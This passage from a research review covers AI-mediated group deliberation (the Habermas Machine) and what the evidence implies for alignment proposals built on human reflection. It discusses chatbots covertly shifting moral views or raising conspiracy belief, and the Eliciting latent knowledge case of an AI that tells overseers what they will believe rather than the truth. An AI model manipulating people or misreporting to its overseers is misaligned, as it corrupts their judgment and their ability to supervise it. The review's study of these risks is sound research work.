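The AI wrote 37% of the messages in the conciliatory groups, and people rarely edited the suggestions they chose to send, so someone who read only the chat might think people agreed more than they did. Essays pose a similar problem. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) notes that essays written with AI help may resemble each other in claims and themes as well as phrasing. To find out whether opinions have converged, researchers should ask people what they think instead of inferring it from text written with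 an AI.

### The Habermas Machine

In 2024, Google DeepMind published the best-known attempt to help groups agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. A group of about five people used it like this:

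1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system combined the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, to select the best drafts.
5. Members ranked the selected statements and privately criticised the winner.
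6. The system wrote new statements using the criticisms, and members ranked those too.

In one experiment, people preferred the AI's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants who had some training and could earn a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the system would do better than professional mediators.

#### How far groups converged

The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of the group on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller side, so a four-to-one split scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person joining the larger side raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

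When people in separate groups read and rated each other's opinions without seeing a group statement, their agreement did not change, so reading other people's views was not enough to bring them closer together. But a statement from a person may work as well as one from an AI, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won. Agreement can also increase without judgment improving. In Córdova and colleagues' experiment, AI facilitators made groups agree more often, but unanimous groups were right about as often with them as without them.

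#### Minority views

Tessler and colleagues used a language model to place each opinion and group statement on a line between the two sides of the question. In 96% of cases, the group statement fell within the range of the members' own opinions, as a compromise should. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the criticisms, that weight rose to 0.36, slightly more than the minority's share of the group.

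People's own opinions, however, moved towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. If people had changed sides at random, majorities would have tended to shrink, because they have more members to lose. So a statement can represent a minority generously while people in that minority still drift towards the majority. Anyone using such a system should report both the wording of the statement and how members' opinions changed.

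#### Compromise or the model's influence

The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Agreement rose again, but separate groups also tended to move in the same direction on five of the nine questions. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

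Many groups moved the same way, which would be less likely if each had only found the middle of its own opinions. They may all have found the same arguments convincing, or the AI may have favoured one side. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further towards a side when more of the AI's statements leaned that way, and found no reliable link (p = 0.15). This is some evidence against a biased AI, but the AI may still have had a small bias, or made some arguments sound more reasonable than others. A stronger test would give the same questions to groups with different AI models and to groups with human mediators.

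#### Later criticism

Critics have mostly questioned the system's aim, not its results. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises two further objections. Volpe argues that Habermas did not think discussion should be organised to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that choosing what the system maximises, which data it learns from and how it combines rankings means deciding what deliberation is for.

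The researchers had anticipated part of this criticism. They noted that a group statement can describe a continuing disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. A later review, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), adds that designers could change the voting rule to give minorities more weight. That would make the value judgment easier to see, but someone would still have to make it. An organisation that uses a system like this could publish the members' original opinions beside the final statement to show readers which disagreements the wording hides.

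## What the results mean for alignment proposals that rely on human reflection

The Habermas Machine treats people's opinions after criticism and discussion as a better guide than their first opinions. Several proposals for aligning powerful AI systems apply the same idea on a far larger scale. Nobody can write down everything a very capable AI should aim for, so these proposals have it aim for what people would want after reflecting well. That would be a poor target if reflection only made people more confident in the views they already held, or moved them toward whatever conclusions their AI guide happened to favor.

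### What reflection is meant to deliver

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is actually in box B. Anyone who hands him box A has followed his decision but not his "volition", which is roughly what he would choose if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligent AI work out the volition of all humanity. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. It would act where these predicted wishes agreed.

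In this scheme, the AI predicts the result of people's reflection, so nobody has to do the reflecting. Yudkowsky names three things that make a prediction less trustworthy. Spread means a person could end up with many different wishes. Muddle means the wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person today. If the predictions are too chaotic, the AI should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing. The scheme is meant to find out what kind of AI, if any, people would want next, and its result need not be a final plan for the future.

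The long reflection is a proposal for real people to do the thinking. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and similar disasters, and then take its time to decide what future it wants. William MacAskill, who promoted the idea with Ord, describes it in an essay for the research organisation Forethought as a stable period in which people debate what a good life is and work out what the most flourishing society would be. MacAskill now treats it as one version of "viatopia", a position from which humanity could steer towards excellent futures without yet knowing what those futures look like.

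Indirect normativity means defining an AI's goal by the result of a process instead of stating the goal directly. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a possible world as how good a person would judge it after idealised reflection. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) gives a precise goal of this kind, in which a simulated person deliberates for a very long time and then specifies what the AI should pursue. Christiano considered it the first precise goal that would not obviously end terribly, but not an adequate solution to controlling AI.

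A later version, in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), replaces the single long deliberation with a chain of small decisions:

1. The AI predicts what several possible versions of a person would be like tomorrow, depending on what it does today.
2. The person asks about these versions and picks the one they would most trust to decide for them. They can judge by simple things, such as whether that version is safe and has eaten.
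3. The AI predicts whom the chosen version would pick in turn, and continues along the chain.
4. The AI takes the action that the last person in the chain would like best.

People early in the chain hand the decision to someone who has had longer to learn, so they do not need to understand the distant future. The AI does not need to predict that person's opinions in detail either, because it can keep people safe, gain resources for them, and wait until they know what they want.

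Recent plans to improve deliberation with AI are more modest. Tessler and colleagues wanted statements that a divided group could endorse, and Li and colleagues wanted people to come to discussions better prepared. Researchers can test these systems because they already exist. The grander proposals rest on some of the same assumptions, though researchers can't test them directly.

### Better judgment

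Yudkowsky's formula lists knowing more separately from thinking faster, and the experiments give much stronger evidence that knowing more changes people's conclusions than that extra thought does. Conspiracy believers changed their minds when an AI gave them facts that answered their reasons for believing. Asking people to think harder about what they already knew, as Koriat and colleagues and the Behavioural Insights Team's reflective chatbot did, had less effect on their answers. A long reflection might therefore achieve much less if people kept going over the same facts than if they kept finding new ones.

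Moral questions have no agreed answers to check against, but Yudkowsky's phrase about being the people we wish we were suggests a way to test for improvement. In another of the paper's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve. He says that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition because it would horrify Fred once his hatred faded. Researchers could study milder conflicts of this kind by asking people in advance which considerations should not affect their judgment, such as a defendant's accent, and then measuring whether an aid reduces the influence of those considerations. The test would show whether reflection brings people closer to their own standards, and researchers would not have to decide which moral view is correct.

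### Errors over many steps

*Eliciting latent knowledge* concedes that a chain of delegation could go wrong if people introduce a small error at each step. It argues that ordinary life carries the same risk, since people's choices today always shape who they will be tomorrow.

How serious the risk is depends on whether people can recover. Suppose each day brings a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake that nobody ever corrects. After ten years, the chance of having avoided every such mistake is 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,650 times, or about 3%. Now suppose that people who have gone wrong have a one-in-a-hundred chance each day of recovering. In the long run, the share of time they spend on course is:

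correction rate ÷ (correction rate + error rate) = 0.01 ÷ 0.011 = 91%

In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment, judges who started with a wrong answer corrected it roughly 45% of the time after one session, whether with a debate or a single consultant. Judges who started with the right answer abandoned it roughly 15% of the time after a debate and 31% after a consultancy. If every further session had the same effect, accuracy would level off at about 75% with debates and 60% with consultancies.

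The real rates would change over time, because someone who has resisted an argument once will probably resist it again. But the calculation shows why a longer process is not necessarily better. Extra sessions bring people closer to a level of accuracy that depends on how often they correct errors and how often they make new ones, and nobody knows either rate for moral views.

### Dependence on the guide and the path

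If a different AI would have led the same people to a different conclusion, the conclusion depends as much on the AI as on the people. Short experiments show that this can happen. Krügel and colleagues' participants tended to follow ChatGPT's moral advice whichever answer it gave, and Costello and colleagues found that an AI could raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it could lower it.

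Early guesses can also determine people's final conclusions, as in Batista and Griffiths's model of a chatbot that picks evidence to fit what each person says. More time would not help these people, because each additional conversation supplies more evidence of the same kind.

Other results are more reassuring. Li and colleagues' neutral chatbot made little difference to how far opinions had moved by the end, and Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Telling Costello and colleagues' AI to make only accurate claims reduced its persuasiveness much more when it promoted conspiracy theories than when it argued against them. Which AI guides people's reflection may therefore matter less when the AI has to be accurate.

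None of these experiments tested whether the order of arguments matters. Researchers could test this by having everyone talk to two AI systems, one arguing for a policy and one against, and randomly deciding which comes first. If people's views still differed by order a month later, that would be direct evidence of path dependence. Comparing averages would not be enough, because some people might favor the first AI and others the second, and the effects could cancel out. Repeating the test on many policies would show whether each person tends to side with whichever AI they heard first.

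#### A proposed defence against manipulation

*Eliciting latent knowledge* warns of a related danger. Suppose someone watches a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer designed to make them value paperclips. Five years later, they devote their life to making paperclips, and at no point could they have noticed anything wrong. People do seem to miss this sort of influence, since Rathje and colleagues' participants thought an agreeable chatbot was unbiased.

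The proposed defence works without anyone detecting the manipulation. Before watching, the person had no preference between this advertisement and thousands of others. The AI can predict what they would value after each one, and if almost all of these possible future selves think a world of paperclips would be bad, it can discount the one who disagrees. In Krügel and colleagues' experiment, this would mean predicting what a person would say after each of many possible pieces of advice, instead of relying on their answer after the one they happened to read.

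But a rare experience can also be a good one. *Eliciting latent knowledge* gives the example of air. People might slowly lose their reason in most possible atmospheres, and it would be absurd to discount the sane ones because they breathed an unusual mixture. It therefore makes an exception for conditions like those in which humans evolved. That exception covers the air people breathe, but it may not cover what they learn. If only one chatbot in a thousand mentions the decisive fact about a policy, the people who hear it will reach an unusual conclusion for a good reason. To work, this defence would have to distinguish these people from the victims of the advertisement, and nobody has tried it on real participants.

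### Convergence for good reasons

Coherent extrapolated volition needs people's wishes to agree on at least some things, and advocates of the long reflection hope that debate will bring people closer to a shared answer. The chain of delegation depends much less on agreement because each person could have their own chain, though people whose chains led to different conclusions would still have to live in the same world.

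In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) doubt that people will fully agree. If there are moral facts, the correct view might be too strange to motivate anyone. If there are none, people who start from different places have little reason to arrive at the same very specific values. They think it more plausible that some people will converge and then bargain with the rest, though threats and extortion could spoil the bargaining.

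Experiments also raise the worry that people can come to agree without judging any better, as seems to have happened in many of the facilitated groups in Córdova et al. The medical trainees in He et al. are a more hopeful case, because they learned from the same AI without all making the same errors.

Changes in confidence matter for a system like Yudkowsky's, which gives wishes more weight when people hold them with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. In his 2004 paper, a strong and clear preference held by 10% of people can outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. This protects minorities who care deeply, but it also favors entrenched views. If a flattering chatbot made one side more certain without giving it better reasons, that side would still gain influence. Yudkowsky had second thoughts about these rules in the same paper, because they might make it too hard to replace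 the first design with a better one. Any other scheme that weights opinions by their strength will have the same problem with unearned confidence.

### Earned confidence

Each proposal relies more on people's judgments after reflection than on their judgments before it. On questions with correct answers, that reliance is often misplaced, as it was for Rahman and colleagues' overconfident judges and for many of Jones and colleagues' students.

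A lasting change of view on a moral question does not show that a person's confidence is justified, because participants in Teng and colleagues' study still held, two weeks later, views that a chatbot had covertly given them. People's approval of the process is also weak evidence, because someone who has been persuaded will naturally think well of whatever persuaded them. In Li and colleagues' experiment, neutral reflection did not leave people noticeably more certain than watching an unrelated video did. That is a reason to prefer neutral guides, but it doesn't show that the certainty people already had was justified.

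### Carlsmith's argument

These findings leave open the possibility that reflection would work well under ideal conditions. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that even ideal reflection may have no single correct result. He is criticising the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of that person would value it. On this view, no independent moral truth could show whether the idealisation went well.

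Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons that the present Carlsmith can't understand, and says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It might be seeing something precious, or it might have become an alien whose values no longer have anything to do with his. To decide, he needs to know which ways of improving a person count as ideal. Carlsmith considers three ways to choose one and finds problems with each:

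- **Pick a process that is best for everyone, such as giving people all the facts.** People might reach different values depending on the order in which they learned things. Facts also don't settle how to trade one value against another.
- **Use the process the person already prefers.** People have conflicting preferences about how to reflect, and they can be wrong about them. Someone might prefer a process that leaves them permanently deceived.
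- **Use the process an idealised version of the person would choose.** This is circular, because it takes a process to produce the idealised version. A process that brainwashed someone could also make them approve of the brainwashing.

Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. Even if ten copies of a person spend a thousand years examining each step, one can still ask why there weren't a hundred copies, or who checked the copies' work.

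In one of Carlsmith's examples, which resembles the experiments, a novel contains no false statements but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether reading it would bring insight or a kind of brainwashing, knowing that afterwards it will seem like insight. One possible test is whether the method of persuasion would have worked just as well for any other message. Costello and colleagues came close to running that test. Their unrestricted AI failed it, and the version limited to accurate claims came nearer to passing. Carlsmith warns that the test isn't sufficient, however. People's attachment to their home town would fail it, because they would have grown attached to a different town if they had been born there, yet few would call that attachment illegitimate. Some harmful ideas might also pass, because it is their content that persuades people.

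#### Replies

Different forms of reflection might still converge if they went on long enough. Carlsmith says this would be convenient but sees no guarantee of it. The experiments can't show whether it would happen, because people who disagree after an hour might agree after a century. Yudkowsky also left the question open, writing that different starting definitions might lead to different stable endpoints or to essentially the same one.

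Perhaps reflection doesn't need to reach a single endpoint. Carlsmith points out that hardly any plausible idealised version of a person would want to torture cats or spend their life eating bricks. If nearly all of these versions reject something, their other disagreements don't matter much for that decision. This fits Yudkowsky's suggestion that an AI should act more readily on predicted warnings than on predicted requests, especially requests that people today can't understand. But many choices are less one-sided, and the idealised versions could still agree because of a shared influence.

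Another answer is to move in small steps. People could first remove obvious obstacles to good thinking, such as exhaustion or the threat of war, and let their slightly improved selves choose the next step. Carlsmith accepts this as a useful rule of thumb. It avoids handing everything at once to a being that people can't understand, but people must still judge what counts as an improvement at each step, and small steps can add up to a large error.

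People who believe in an independent moral truth can reject Carlsmith's starting point and say that a good process is one that tends to find that truth. But they still need a way to recognise such a process without already knowing the answers, so they face much the same practical problem as those who accept it.

Carlsmith responds by treating idealised selves as advisers instead of authorities. A person can give great weight to what a calmer or better-informed version of themselves would say, but they still have to choose. For an AI developer, this would mean that they can't hand all responsibility for deciding what an AI should do to a process. Somebody has to choose the process, and should be able to defend that choice to the people it affects.

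### Whether short experiments are relevant

Most of the experiments with AI aids lasted less than an hour, and the participants were paid volunteers with little at stake. The proposals, by contrast, describe people who are well informed, have years or centuries to think, and are free from ordinary pressures. Seeing someone give in to a chatbot after ten minutes may therefore teach us nothing about what they would believe after years of study. Yudkowsky's idealisation is meant to remove the ignorance and haste that cause many of the errors in these experiments.

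The objection is right that a short experiment, whatever its results, cannot show what humanity would value after a long reflection. But any real process has to begin with the people, AI systems, institutions and disagreements that exist when it starts. Yudkowsky made a similar point about design. To ask what humanity wants, programmers would first have to build a version that works well enough to answer very complex questions, and judge whether it was satisfactory. In the chain of delegation, the first person to choose a successor is someone alive today, who would rely on an AI's answers to do so.

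Some findings are more likely than others to apply to the reflection these proposals rely on. Volunteers who skim a text to finish sooner would probably do better with more time and a decision they cared about. Selected evidence is a harder problem to fix, because it can mislead even a perfect reasoner who doesn't know it was selected. The need for feedback also seems likely to persist. Without feedback, the students in Jones and colleagues' study could not tell a reliable adviser from an unreliable one, and people reflecting on moral questions may never get any.

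Longer experiments would help separate these cases. Researchers could randomly assign people to different AI systems, to human discussion groups, or to reading alone, and follow them for a year while they think about a few policies. If the groups' views first moved apart and later came back together, that would suggest the guide's influence fades. If they stayed apart, that would be a serious problem for any plan that treats the result of reflection as humanity's considered view.

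### Human judges of AI systems

Developers also rely on human judgment for a narrower task, checking whether an AI's answers are correct. The evidence applies much better to this task, because researchers can choose questions with known answers and measure how often people catch mistakes.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* is mainly about how to train an AI to report what it knows. Its running example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI may know that a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera, while the people watching the video think the diamond is safe. If they train the AI by rewarding answers that look right to them, and they make systematic mistakes, an AI that predicts what they will believe can score better than one that reports the truth.

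One suggested remedy is to penalise an answer only when people are confident that it is wrong, and to have another AI point out how they might be mistaken. People could then be unsure about many questions without harming the training. According to the text, there are many promising ways to deal with imperfect judgments, but people's confident judgments would have to be very reliable. If training took 10,000 examples, the error rate of those judgments would need to be well below one in 10,000.

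The judges in the debate experiments fell far short of that. Carro and colleagues found that about one in four high-confidence judgments was wrong. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the questions were deliberately hard and one AI always defended a false answer. Developers could choose easier questions and let people check the evidence themselves. But they can't assume that confident judgments are reliable, since participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' study were very confident in a bad AI's answers.

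A human judge also needs to contribute something the AI doesn't already provide. Recchia and colleagues' participants were no more accurate than the AI, even after reading arguments for both answers. But overall accuracy may be the wrong measure for supervision, since the judge's job is to catch the AI's errors, and reading both sides did help participants do that.

Success at this task would help the more ambitious proposals, but it would not be enough to complete them. Someone choosing between possible futures needs true answers about what would happen in each. But even if they can judge perfectly whether an AI has described a future correctly, they may still be unsure whether that future would be good.

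### Safeguards

The table compares the evidence for several safeguards on questions with correct answers and on questions of value.

| Safeguard | Questions with correct answers | Questions of value |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing advisers | Caused about half as many new errors as a single adviser who was wrong half the time, but helped little when the adviser was usually right | Nobody has tested whether people reach better-founded views or just follow the more skilful side |
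| Private record of first views | Shows who changed, and keeps independent judgments that a group can combine | Revealed that minorities drifted towards majorities, but did not prevent it |
| Prompt feedback | Taught people to correct for an overconfident AI and to rely less on one that kept making mistakes | Not possible without an agreed answer |
| Advisers limited to accurate claims | Greatly weakened arguments for conspiracy theories | Untested, and a moral argument may contain few claims that anyone can check |
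| Several different advisers | Three did better than one on two of three prediction tasks | Untested, and similar AI systems may share the same moral leanings |
| Later test without AI | Showed that conspiracy beliefs stayed weaker for two months | Showed that moral ratings stayed changed for two weeks, but not that the change was an improvement |

Having people privately record their initial views takes little effort and is easiest to justify for moral questions. Using advisers that argue opposing sides also makes sense where a single AI might be pushing its own view.

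Feedback has the strongest evidence behind it but is the hardest to transfer to moral questions. A partial substitute is feedback on the factual parts of a moral question. Someone deciding whether to support shorter prison sentences could predict their effect on reoffending, see the results from places that have tried them, and learn how far to trust an AI's predictions. This would keep factual errors from being mistaken for moral disagreements, though it would not tell them how to weigh safety against mercy.

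When nobody can check the result of reflection, keeping decisions reversible is sensible. The proposals already tend to do this. Yudkowsky would have the AI leave options open where people's future wishes are unpredictable, and *Eliciting latent knowledge* assumes that AI systems will mostly wait while people work out what they want. Waiting has drawbacks, especially if less cautious rivals gain power in the meantime. Compromise is easier on smaller decisions. For example, a government that used an AI-guided assembly to set prison policy could give the policy an expiry date and, before renewing it, put the question to new members with a different AI.
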